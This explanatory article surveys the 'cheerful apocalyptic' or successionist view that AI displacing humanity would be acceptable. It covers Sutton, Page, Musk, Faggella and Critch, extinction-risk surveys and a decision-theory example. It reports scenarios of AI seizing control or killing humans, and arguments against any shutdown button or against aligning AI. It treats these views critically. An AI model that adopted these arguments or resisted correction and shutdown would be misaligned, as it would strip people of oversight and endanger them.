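# The "Cheerful Apocalyptic" Position: Accepting Human Replacement by Advanced AI

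## What is the "cheerful apocalyptic" position?

The cheerful apocalyptic position is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for advanced artificial intelligence to displace humanity. Its holders usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. No such system exists yet, but they think superintelligences could one day run the world, and perhaps populate it, without people. Most people who take that prospect seriously regard it as a catastrophe to prevent, but cheerful apocalyptics see it as more like a change of generations, and some look forward to it.

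The name comes from David A. Price's essay "AI Doom? No Problem.", published in the Wall Street Journal on 4 October 2025. The people he wrote about had not chosen it. The same family of views is often called successionism, a term that one of their critics had proposed a year earlier.

### Price's third camp

Price came across the view in a retweet on X of a post by Richard Sutton, a University of Alberta computer scientist who has since won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. According to extracts from the essay in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton had asked why an AI should not become more powerful if it became smarter than people and so was able to.

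Until then, Price had sorted AI leaders and researchers into two camps, according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, an article for the technology site Futurism. The optimists believed that alignment, making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what humans intend or value, would not be a major problem. The "doomers" wanted to halt development before an unaligned superintelligence killed everyone. Thelot makes a similar distinction in *The AI Apocalypse*, where optimists expect machines smarter than the smartest humans to bring an era of abundance and doomers expect them to bring harm.

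People in the field often express where they stand between these camps as a p(doom), their own probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked on controlling AI since 2012, gave an unusually high estimate of about 85% in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024) for the chance that humanity would not survive the transition to advanced AI. He attributed 35 percentage points to losing control of one of the first systems with general, human-level abilities, and the other 50 to a slower process in which people hand the economy over to machines and die out some years later.

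A p(doom) measures only the likelihood that AI will end humanity. Optimists and doomers disagree about the number, but both assume that this outcome would be terrible. Price found people who did not share that assumption, and he summed up their attitude with the question "what's the big deal, anyway?"

He called theirs a niche position with influential believers. He observed that they sometimes write as though they were only predicting, but he found two value judgements in their doctrines. One is a distaste for the human body, which they see as a slow and fragile vessel, and the other is a version of "might makes right". These are a critic's interpretations, and they fit some believers better than others. The second is close to the view Price reports of Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, who wanted digital minds to be unrestrained so that the best minds could win. It does not fit Daniel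 Faggella, an AI entrepreneur who wants humanity to build a "worthy successor", because someone who believed that might makes right would not need a standard of worthiness.

### A forecast, a value judgement and a policy

Price's label covers three claims that are often made together but do not depend on one another. The first is a forecast that AI will, or may, displace humans. The second is a value judgement that this would not be bad, or would be good. The third is a policy position that nobody should therefore hold AI back.

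People can forecast that AI will displace humans without approving of it. Critch, for example, thinks displacement is more likely than not and has organised much of his working life around preventing it. Forecasts also vary in strength, from "this could happen some day" to "nobody can stop this now", and a person who believes the stronger version may stop asking whether the result would be good.

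The value judgement makes the position distinctive, and it also varies in strength. Sutton told Price that displacement might be "OK". Page, by the account that Price repeats, called digital life "desirable". Faggella goes further and treats creating a successor as the purpose of building AI. His position differs considerably from Sutton's, because someone who finds an outcome tolerable has no reason yet to work towards it.

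Anyone who defends one of these grades has to explain why a world of machines could matter in the way that a world of people does. Part of the question is whether machines could have moral status, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. Most people think a dog has moral status and a stone doesn't. Substrate neutrality is the claim that it makes no moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. Price reports this as the cheerful apocalyptics' central premise. In his account, they hold that flesh and silicon are merely different substrates for consciousness, and that the biological kind is worth no more than the digital kind. Anyone who still favours humans then faces the charge of speciesism, a term from the debate about the treatment of animals that means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species.

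Substrate neutrality implies a way to value a digital mind if one exists, but it does not settle whether any given machine has a mind. Nor does equal worth by itself make replacement harmless, since getting rid of either human or silicon minds would need a justification. Landymore also objects that the cheerful apocalyptics treat humanity as an expendable stepping stone while assuming that the universe has a direction. He sees no reason to believe in such a cosmic task. His objection applies to those who speak of evolution's next stage, but not to someone who says only that happy machines would be a good thing.

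The policy can mean at least two things. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Sigal Samuel of Vox describes people who think it is wrong to hold AI back and wrong even to align it with human values. Holding AI back is different from aligning it. An executive may oppose every pause in development and still spend heavily on alignment, and a doomer may want a pause precisely because alignment has not worked.

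A person can accept the forecast and the value judgement but reject the policy. Someone might expect machines to take over eventually, and think that a civilisation of curious, contented machines would be at least as good as ours, yet still want to stop the companies that are building AI today. She may doubt that their systems would be curious or contented, or would feel anything at all. A mistake about this would be permanent, while a delay of a few decades would matter little compared with the length of the future she hopes for. She may also think that people now alive have a right not to be pushed aside without their consent, however good the result.

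The value judgement supports the policy only if we also assume that the successor we are on course to build is one of the good ones, that we would lose something important by waiting, and that the gain would outweigh any wrong to those displaced. Much of the dispute is about these assumptions.

### Conditional and unconditional acceptance

Landymore, paraphrasing Price's essay, describes the cheerful apocalyptics' philosophy as the view that advanced artificial life forms should be let loose whatever happens, and if they surpass us, so be it. His paraphrase has shaped how many readers understand the position. It describes unconditional acceptance. Under conditional acceptance, replacement is all right only if the successor has certain valued traits, such as consciousness.

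Of the people Price names, Page comes nearest to the unconditional version. Faggella plainly holds a conditional one, because the phrase "worthy successor" implies that there could be unworthy successors. Sutton is harder to place. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, he said it would be OK "if it was really true that we were holding the universe back". But he also compared AIs to children and asked whether any parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Refusing the button means giving up the means to act if the condition turns out to be false, so Sutton's acceptance is close to unconditional in practice, even though he states a condition.

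Conditions can also be too weak to matter. If the only requirement is that the better minds prevail, and prevailing is the evidence of being better, then no outcome could fail the test and the view is effectively unconditional. Price probably had this in mind when he wrote of "might makes right". A condition matters only if people can check it before the handover, without waiting to see who wins.

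An unconditional accepter could release an AI without finding anything out first, but a conditional accepter would need to know a great deal, including whether the system has experiences and what it would do with the world. That gives the conditional accepter a reason to fund research, steer development and possibly slow it. On those points, a strict conditional accepter may be closer to the doomers than to Page.

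### Successionism

Critch put forward the more common name, successionism, in the 12 October 2024 post that contains his 85% estimate. He chose it "for lack of a better term" and defined it as accepting machines as a successor species that replaces humanity. To count as a successionist, a person must foresee that AIs will bring about human extinction within our lifetimes, and accept that. Accepting only that AIs will be a new species is not enough.

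He then listed six attitudes that can lead a person to successionism. The first is egoism or tribalism, in people who will die some day anyway and care more about their own goals, which he compared to the attitude of tobacco companies. The second is shortsightedness, which he compared to that of oil executives who ignore global warming. The others are misanthropy, a willingness to sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future (one in which technology carries life beyond its human form), romantic attachment to AIs, and the feeling that AIs are humanity's children. Only the last three resemble the outlook that Price described. Critch counts an executive who knowingly trades human survival for profit as a successionist, even if that executive has never considered the moral worth of machines.

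Critch's account is broad because he was trying to predict what an economy would do, and people's reasons for tolerating extinction matter little to that prediction. He also pointed out that aligning AIs, in the sense of making them obey, would not remove the danger, since an obedient AI's owner may be a successionist.

Samuel, by contrast, defines AI successionists as people who think that AI is our rightful heir and could become our moral superior, and that we should hand over the world to it even if we go extinct. Her definition includes a value judgement and a policy, and it requires people to be willing to accept extinction, whereas Critch's requires them to expect it. Her definition excludes Critch's indifferent executive. It includes an admirer of AI who expects the handover to take five centuries, whom Critch's definition excludes because the extinction would come too late.

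### What "replacement" can mean

Loss of control is the mildest meaning. Humans go on living, perhaps in comfort, while AIs make the decisions that shape the future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence, benevolent if all went well, to rule over humanity permanently. He did not prefer this. He thought that nobody could stop it, and that it was much better than everyone dying. His was resignation, with little cheer in it, and he was helping to build the technology all the same. (Since late 2026 critics have called the plan to let AIs take charge "handoverism", the subject of *Being Against Handoverism*.)

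Humanity might also dwindle, and Critch describes a lethal form of this. He divides the economy into industries that machines need, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, and industries that serve only humans, such as health care, agriculture and entertainment. Once machines can do all the work, the first group can grow without any people in it, while the second declines. Pollution, exhausted resources or war then kill the last humans, most likely between 2040 and 2050 in his forecast. In a gentler form, people have fewer and fewer children and come to see AIs as their descendants. This is the easiest kind of extinction to defend because nobody dies early.

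AI could also kill humans, the case that Price put to Sutton, and it need not do so out of malice. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, Stock grants that superintelligences might dispose of humans as casually as we destroy a hornets' nest, or even without noticing, though he does not believe in the doomsday scenarios.

Control successionism is the claim that AI rather than human judgement should steer the future, whether or not humans survive. Experiential successionism is the claim that a universe with only AIs in it could be as good as, or better than, one with humans. Teslo's acquaintance expects the outcome a control successionist would welcome, but his remarks don't commit him to experiential successionism. The case for control successionism rests mainly on AIs making better decisions than humans, which they could do without any inner life, whereas the case for experiential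 successionism requires AIs to have lives that are worth something.

The last meaning is transformation, in which humans turn into something else by altering their biology, merging with machines, or copying their minds into computers. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's visions of the future, thinks the word "successionism" hides this possibility. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) contrasts autonomous AIs that displace us, like an invasive species on an island, with "posthumans" who would be extensions of ourselves. Many people in the technology industry want the posthuman future but reject displacement by autonomous AIs. To Torres, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, does not seem to be a successionist, but Altman has argued that people can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines.

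Torres counts both as extinction. In a passage that *They might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023) reproduces, Torres distinguishes at least six kinds of human extinction, and says that for most of us the word means that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, even if it leaves mechanical or posthuman successors. Torres acknowledges a "coexistence view", on which ordinary humans remain after posthumans arrive, but considers it wholly implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to the new rulers and would use up resources that the rulers wanted. This prediction about how posthumans would behave may be right, but it does not show that people who hope for coexistence would accept extinction, just as a high p(doom) does not make Critch a successionist.

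This ambiguity matters in deciding who holds the position. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace our species, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands control to it. Taken literally, the metaphor implies that humans lose control but leaves open whether they survive, since a bootloader normally stays on the machine afterwards.

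## Who has held it, and how common is it?

Few well-known people have spoken publicly about AI replacing humanity. Some have endorsed it, some have accepted it under a condition, and others have only predicted it. A few of the most quoted remarks come from private conversations that someone else described years later. To tell who holds the position, we need to know each remark's wording, when it was made and who recorded it.

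### Hugo de Garis

The idea is older than today's AI companies. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children. Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who tried to build artificial brains, wrote *The Artilect War* (2005) about "artilects", or artificial intellects, machines so far beyond us that he compared them to gods. He expected the prospect of building them to split humanity into two political camps. The Cosmists would regard building artilects as the greatest thing our species could do, and would go ahead knowing that artilects might wipe us out. The Terrans would find any such risk unacceptable and would try to stop the work, by force if necessary. De Garis forecast a war between the two camps later this century that would kill billions.

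De Garis described something like Price's third camp twenty years before Price came across it. He sided with the Cosmists, although he described himself as torn. His endorsement was frank, since he did not assume that artilects would be kind to people.

### Larry Page's argument with Musk

Everything we know about Page's view is second-hand. The best-known account, in MIT physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), describes an argument between Page and Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. (Some summaries date the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out.) According to Price's essay, as quoted by Landymore, Page argued that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of speciesism.

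Harsher phrases come from later press coverage, including an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Lovely (2024) draws on that coverage in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, writing that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI and to protect human consciousness as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". The difference between the two versions matters because someone can call digital life a desirable next step and still expect humans to live alongside it, while a person who thinks it sentimental to protect human consciousness has accepted that it may end.

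Page has not confirmed either version. Musk has told the story many times, usually to explain why he helped found OpenAI, and he is not a neutral witness because he comes off as humanity's defender in it. Tegmark had less at stake, so his milder wording is safer to rely on. We have only second-hand reports that Page endorsed the position, and it is unclear how far his endorsement went.

### Richard Sutton, 2015 to 2025

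Sutton's views are much better documented, because he has made similar statements on stage and to journalists for ten years. In a 2015 talk that Lovely quotes, he asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills us all. He then asked whether it was so bad that humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". He was clearly inviting the answer no. He also chose the most violent form of replacement, though he could have made his point with a peaceful one.

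Sutton sounded gentler at a conference in Toronto in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and he questioned who would have the authority to define them. He suggested that we might treat some AIs, though not systems such as self-driving cars, more like citizens than tools. He argued that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that AIs we suppressed might eventually assert themselves as our "successors". He thought humans should not resist the rise of AI, but he hoped that people and machines with different goals would collaborate peacefully, much as people with different goals do now.

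Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who shared the stage, said that the historical record contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance. But Lovely reports that Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, points out that humans have driven hundreds of other species extinct, largely by accident. Agüera y Arcas could fairly reply that an accident is not an extermination, but the absence of malice did not save those species, so it is not enough reason to hope for peaceful coexistence.

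In a July 2023 talk about succession in Shanghai, Sutton said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". This is his clearest endorsement because he recommends a policy as well as judging the outcome.

Sutton's later remarks to Lovely suggest how he could hope for coexistence in one city and advise against resisting displacement in another. "Biological extinction, that's not the point," he said, because the light of humanity, its understanding and its consciousness can go on "without meat humans". If that is what he wants to preserve, he could welcome coexistence without considering the survival of the species essential.

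Sutton's 2025 answers to Price are his most qualified. He told Price that there was nothing "sacred" about our biological form of life, that most species go extinct, and that humans are "the most interesting part of the universe right now" but may not always be. He said he would accept our extinction if we were really holding the universe back. He had attached no such condition to his question in 2015 or to his advice in Shanghai. He may have become more careful, or he may have added the condition because an interviewer pressed him for one. Either way, his position went from acceptance to endorsement to conditional acceptance, and a fair summary should not quote only one of them.

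Landymore observes that Sutton, though revered, does not run a large technology company or design its models. But Sutton has worked in the industry. He was a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and by January 2024 he was working at Keen AGI, a start-up founded by the video-game programmer John Carmack.

Bengio told Lovely that what Page and Sutton want is "playing dice with humanity's future" and should be a crime. When Lovely asked what exactly he would outlaw, Bengio said building AI systems that could overpower humans and that "have their own self-interest by design".

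### Elon Musk and the bootloader

Musk initially opposed this position. He has said that he was content to be a speciesist, as Page had labelled him. OpenAI, which he helped found in 2015, had the stated mission of advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" (Mother Jones, *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life*, 2026).

The bootloader metaphor that alarmed many people in October 2026 was already twelve years old. Arena's *The Silicon Man* reproduces two of Musk's earlier posts using it. On 3 August 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately increasingly probable. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence".

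Musk's forecast hardly changed over those years, but his evaluation of it did. In 2014 he hoped the idea was false and thought its growing probability unfortunate. In 2025 he expressed neither hope nor regret. In his post of 5 October 2026 he presented the bootloader's role as a success. This change of tone is the best evidence that he had come to approve of the outcome.

The post is only one offhand sentence. He wrote it in reply to a user who had pointed out that Musk was already calling the technology "SI", for superintelligence, in 2014. Readers have since interpreted it in quite different ways.

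Gary Marcus took Musk's post as a declaration of intent, writing in a post that Torres reproduces that the "richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor of Musk's company xAI, understood Musk to be claiming that we are building a successor species, and added that Musk had recently suggested that AI models have moral status. The Mother Jones article connects the post to Terafab, a huge chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are planning in Texas. The project's website says "we aspire to be a galactic civilization", and the magazine asked who that "we" was. It loosely paraphrased Musk's post as saying that humanity would fulfil its cosmic purpose by building an AI "that tramples us all". When the magazine asked xAI whether successionism was company policy, xAI did not immediately respond. The article also advises readers to be very skeptical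 of Musk's erratic statements.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, in which Musk had "recast" his old warning so that humanity could count the spread of superintelligence as a success, though he still worried about AI safety.

Musk's longer remarks fit the milder reading better, though not completely. Later in October 2026 he told Isaacson that humans could not possibly stay in control once there was a million times more digital than biological intelligence, so he hoped AI would be nice to us. According to Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026), he also asked for more hopeful stories about AI, since AI systems learn from everything online and should not learn mainly from films like *Terminator*. He imagined AI as a friendly assistant, or perhaps a gardener.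 Someone who hopes AI will treat people well presumably expects people to still exist and wants them to flourish.

Ekonomist's *Elon Musk’tan yapay zeka uyarısı* reports Musk's view that humans might lose control of AI altogether within ten years, and that people could become to AI what chimpanzees are to people. He meant that humans would no longer make the decisions, not that robots would conquer the world. He thought an age of extraordinary abundance was the most likely result, but put the risk of annihilation above zero. He wanted rival companies to examine each other's new models before release, with governments stepping in only as a last resort. But he said that if there were a button to stop AI, nobody should press it.

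Musk's response to the button is more than a prediction, because he would not stop the loss of human control even if he could. So he accepts that AI will run the world, and he may welcome it. He has not said whether he would accept human extinction, though Marcus's phrase "replace humans" assumes that he would.

Altman used the same metaphor to describe a fate to avoid, so the metaphor alone doesn't show that someone accepts human replacement. In a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with the machines. On 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

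### What insiders report

We can learn little about how common this position is from the named individuals who hold it. People usually rely on reports from inside the industry instead, which are vivid but hard to turn into an estimate.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a long-standing critic of Silicon Valley, told Price there is a feeling among AI researchers that ordinary people can't be trusted on this topic because a "reprehensible mind virus" makes them favour humans over AI, when they should get out of the way. He estimated that few people believe this, but said they are "positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier knows this world well, but he was summarising other people's conversations as a critic, and he named nobody. His account is good evidence that such talk goes on, and weaker evidence of how many people take it seriously.

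In September 2025 Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium that Faggella organised on the "worthy successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences. Her report, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes an audience that included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and staff of think tanks that help shape the American government's AI policy. The organisers admitted her on the condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name, because the participants knew their view was taboo.

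One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, argued against the premise of the event and said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella congratulated him on his courage and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". In his own talk, Faggella asked whether humanity was really the best carrier for the "flame of consciousness", and the audience applauded loudly.

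Afterwards a couple of dozen people went for drinks at a nearby hotel, where Samuel found that they wanted different things. Some were transhumanists who hoped humanity would continue in an altered form, while others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind altogether. A biologist wanted AI to work out how people could merge with it. He thought we should then "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. He said only a select group of humans would make the transition.

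A researcher from one of the major AI companies went further and told a journalist that it was fine if no humans survived. He thought the human spirit would live on in AI systems because they learn from text that humans wrote. "So on the cosmic level," he told her, "I'm okay with it." This is first-hand evidence that someone in the industry accepts human extinction outright. His standard for what counts as inheriting the human spirit is also very weak, because any system trained on human writing would meet it, including one that felt nothing or had killed the people who wrote the text.

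Samuel concludes that the view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. Her evidence partly supports this, since people from leading laboratories were interested enough to attend an event on successors, and at least one person who works on AI is untroubled by human extinction. But the invited guests were not a representative sample of AI researchers, and some people attend such events out of curiosity or to disagree, as Carson did. Faggella's remark to Carson also implies that Faggella expected to be in the minority almost anywhere else.

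### Why estimates differ

Other observers' estimates seem to conflict. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (November 2026), Shapiro, who used to hold the view himself, described its advocates as a "growing, but still small, chorus". The essay *why i am not a successionist* gives a much higher estimate, that "a large fraction" of the AI safety and alignment community endorses humanity's replacement by a sufficiently aligned and advanced AI. This would be surprising if true, since their job is to prevent disaster. The essay presents the estimate as an impression and gives no figures.

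Teslo, who had been living in San Francisco for only three weeks, wrote that many people there see yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Torres writes that about 8.3 billion people, nearly everyone on Earth, do not want superintelligence or other digital beings to take over. Torres uses the number to emphasize how tiny and powerful the movement is, and does not base it on a poll.

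These observers are partly counting different people. Shapiro means people who openly describe humanity as a stepping stone for machine life. The essay on the safety community concerns people who would accept a successor if it were good enough, and Teslo's acquaintances expect to lose control but not necessarily to die. Open advocates could plausibly be rare while a larger group would accept replacement under favourable conditions.

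Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read among people who discuss AI risk, belongs to that larger group. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* he writes that he would be "more willing to accept AIs as a successor to humans" if they were clearly many distinct individuals, and he also cares whether they would be conscious and have art and curiosity. He has not called for replacement, and would count among those who accept it under demanding conditions but not among those working towards it. Torres counts him as a "pro-extinctionist" because Alexander wants a future in which people can turn themselves into digital beings. Estimates of the movement's size will vary widely as long as people disagree about cases like his.

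Not every industry leader shares the resignation that Teslo met. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a November 2026 post by Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, who wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He called for a technology that gives all humans more agency, which he thought would require the whole industry to depart from its default path. Executives' public statements are imperfect evidence of their private beliefs, since few customers or regulators would welcome an executive's support for human replacement. Still, Wang evidently thought the idea had enough support to be worth rejecting publicly.

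### What surveys measure

The surveys that commentators often cite in this debate do not measure how common the view is. Lovely cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which nearly half put the chance that advanced AI would lead to "human extinction or [a] similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10 per cent or more. Like any p(doom) estimate, these answers do not show how many respondents would dread that outcome and how many would welcome it.

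Polls of the public come a little closer to measuring how common the position is. In almost every American survey from 2023, more people than not thought that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Strong majorities in the United States and Britain told pollsters they did not want AI at or beyond the human level. Most of them probably would not want such an AI to replace humanity either. But people can oppose human-level AI because they fear for their jobs or distrust the companies, without having considered a world that contains only machines.

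To measure the position directly, a pollster would have to ask people to judge human replacement without asking how likely it is. Respondents could suppose that humans had died out and conscious, flourishing AIs had replaced them, and then say whether this was better or worse than a future with humans in it. The pollster would need separate questions for AIs that weren't conscious, and for whether the humans had agreed to be replaced. Otherwise someone like Alexander and someone like the researcher on the hotel balcony could give the same answer for very different reasons.

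*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some indirect evidence of how common the position is. It used a group of language models to break down what guests said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorting each speaker's premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and value judgements. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their claims about causes. In the pair the paper examined most closely, the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about such matters as how quickly dangerous abilities would arrive and whether we could recover from a failure.

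If many prominent experts were content to see humanity replaced, we might expect more of these arguments to depend on values, so the result suggests that the attitude is uncommon in public debate. But the evidence is limited. One host chose the guests, and the researchers analysed only the reasoning people expressed, which may differ from what they privately believe. The speakers also left more than 40 per cent of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them by assuming each speaker was coherent. This is a particular weakness here because people may not admit to this attitude in public, and those at Faggella's symposium would not let a journalist print their names.

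## How does it differ from alignment optimism and from doom?

Alignment optimists and doomers disagree mainly about how likely AI is to displace humans, while cheerful apocalyptics differ from both on how bad that would be.

Most attempts to classify expert opinion use only the first question. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts experts by what they predict. Believers in the "dominance doctrine" expect whoever first builds a superintelligence to keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Those in the "extinction doctrine" group expect humanity to lose control, and then to die out or become permanently powerless. Those in the "replacement doctrine" group expect AI to replace people at many kinds of work, but not to end or remake civilisation. Under this scheme, someone who looks forward to a machine takeover belongs in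 the extinction group, along with people who want to ban the technology.

The camps separate more clearly when all three questions are considered:

| Camp | How likely is displacement? | How bad would it be? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment optimist | Unlikely, because AI will do what people intend | Terrible | Build advanced AI and align it along the way |
| Doomer | Likely if development goes on as it is | Terrible | Pause or stop |
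| Unconditional successionist | Likely, perhaps inevitable | Acceptable or good | Release advanced AI and leave it free |
| Conditional successionist | Likely sooner or later | Good with the right successor, terrible with the wrong one | Find out what the right successor would be before building it |
| Transhumanist | Likely unless people change too | Bad if machines push people aside, good if people become the successors | Enhance people or merge them with machines |
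| Sceptic of superintelligence | Very unlikely, because no such AI is coming soon | Bad, but too remote to plan for | Deal with the harms AI does now |

Few people fit a row exactly. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He is as alarmed as a doomer, but he works for a company that builds the technology. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose estimate is at least 10%, says in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk.

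Larry Page reportedly argued that if we let digital minds be free, "the outcome is almost certain to be good", according to The Nation. Alignment optimists also expect a good outcome, but because they think people will have shaped what the AI wants. Page expected it from leaving the AI alone, and he did not include human control in what he meant by "good".

Sceptics dispute a forecast that doomers and successionists share. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of doom are too vague to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily make a virus to wipe us out, because each step must happen in the right order and under the right conditions. Xing's objection applies only to violent extinction,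 while Khlaaf's applies equally to people who promise a glorious machine civilisation without saying how it would come about.

### Why agreeing on the odds is not enough

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the second question. Suppose a company can either release a powerful AI or shelve it, and let shelving it have a value of 0. If the company releases the AI and humans keep their place, the world gains 1. If the AI displaces humans, the result has the value D. With p as the probability of displacement, the expected value of release is

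(1 − p) × 1 + p × D = 1 − p(1 − D).

For any D below 1, this is positive when p is less than 1/(1 − D).

Someone who thinks displacement would be a hundred times as bad as success would be good sets D at −100. The threshold is then 1/101, so release is worthwhile only if p is below about 1%. Someone who thinks a world of machines would be half as good as a successful human future sets D at +0.5. The value of release then falls from 1 when displacement is impossible to 0.5 when it is certain. Because the value stays above zero, release is worthwhile at every p.

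Suppose both of them put p at 20%. The first gives release an expected value of −19.2, and the second gives it +0.9. They could keep refining their shared estimate of p and still disagree about whether to release the AI. The second person values a human future twice as highly as replacement. To favor release, she only has to think that replacement is better than not releasing the AI.

A conditional successionist has to work out D before she can use the formula. Suppose she values a worthy successor at +0.5 and an unworthy one at −100, and thinks the two equally likely. Her D is then the average, −49.75, and release is worthwhile only if p is below about 2%. She would be content with a worthy successor, but her threshold for release is nearly as strict as the doomer's. For her D to reach zero, she would have to be about 99.5% sure that the successor would be worthy.

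These values are invented, and some people would reject the whole calculation because they think people have a right not to be displaced without their consent, however large the benefit. In the example, the only alternative to release is shelving the AI forever, but a company could also wait and learn more.

### What researchers think the odds are

The best-known estimates of p come from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 of them. In one version of its main question, it asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

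*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most respondents were neither confident optimists nor confident doomers. It found that 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if AI surpassed humans at every task. But 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

AI Impacts held its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the extinction question had doubled to 10%. The mean had risen only to 18.3%, so opinion may have moved less than the median suggests, especially since people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of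 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited responded. It thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it sampled from. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 survey's question. However, AI Impacts found that for each of four differently worded questions, between a third and a half of participants answered at least 10%, so the result does not depend on one wording.

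Estimates also vary greatly depending on who gives them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. It also cites a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the discussion began. People who attend an event on extinction are more likely than most to worry about it, and their question was worded a little differently.

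If the 2024 median of 10% is used in the release example, release breaks even when D is −9. Someone who accepts that estimate should withhold the AI if they think displacement would be more than nine times as bad as success would be good, and release it otherwise. However, the survey's question covers both extinction and a permanent loss of power, and many people would give those two outcomes very different values.

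AI Impacts also asked the same respondents what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. So about half put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but only about a third wanted to slow down. Some of them may expect faster progress to make AI safer, or may think the benefits justify the risk, and a few may not mind the outcome. The published figures don't show which of these reasons applied.

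### Who steers and who feels

The camps also disagree about whether AI should steer the future (control successionism) and whether a universe with only AIs could be as good as one with people (experiential successionism). A person can accept either claim and reject the other.

Control successionism comes in degrees. In the mildest form, people still choose the laws but use AI to build better institutions. For example, an AI that we could prove was incorruptible might run a tax office more fairly than human officials, who can be biased or corrupt. A stronger form replaces presidents and prime ministers with a system that collects everyone's preferences and works out a plan based on them. If nobody checked the plan, a small mistake in how the system measured those preferences could grow into a large one. The strongest form holds that AIs, not humans, should decide the world's future and even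 the course of each person's life, as they see fit.

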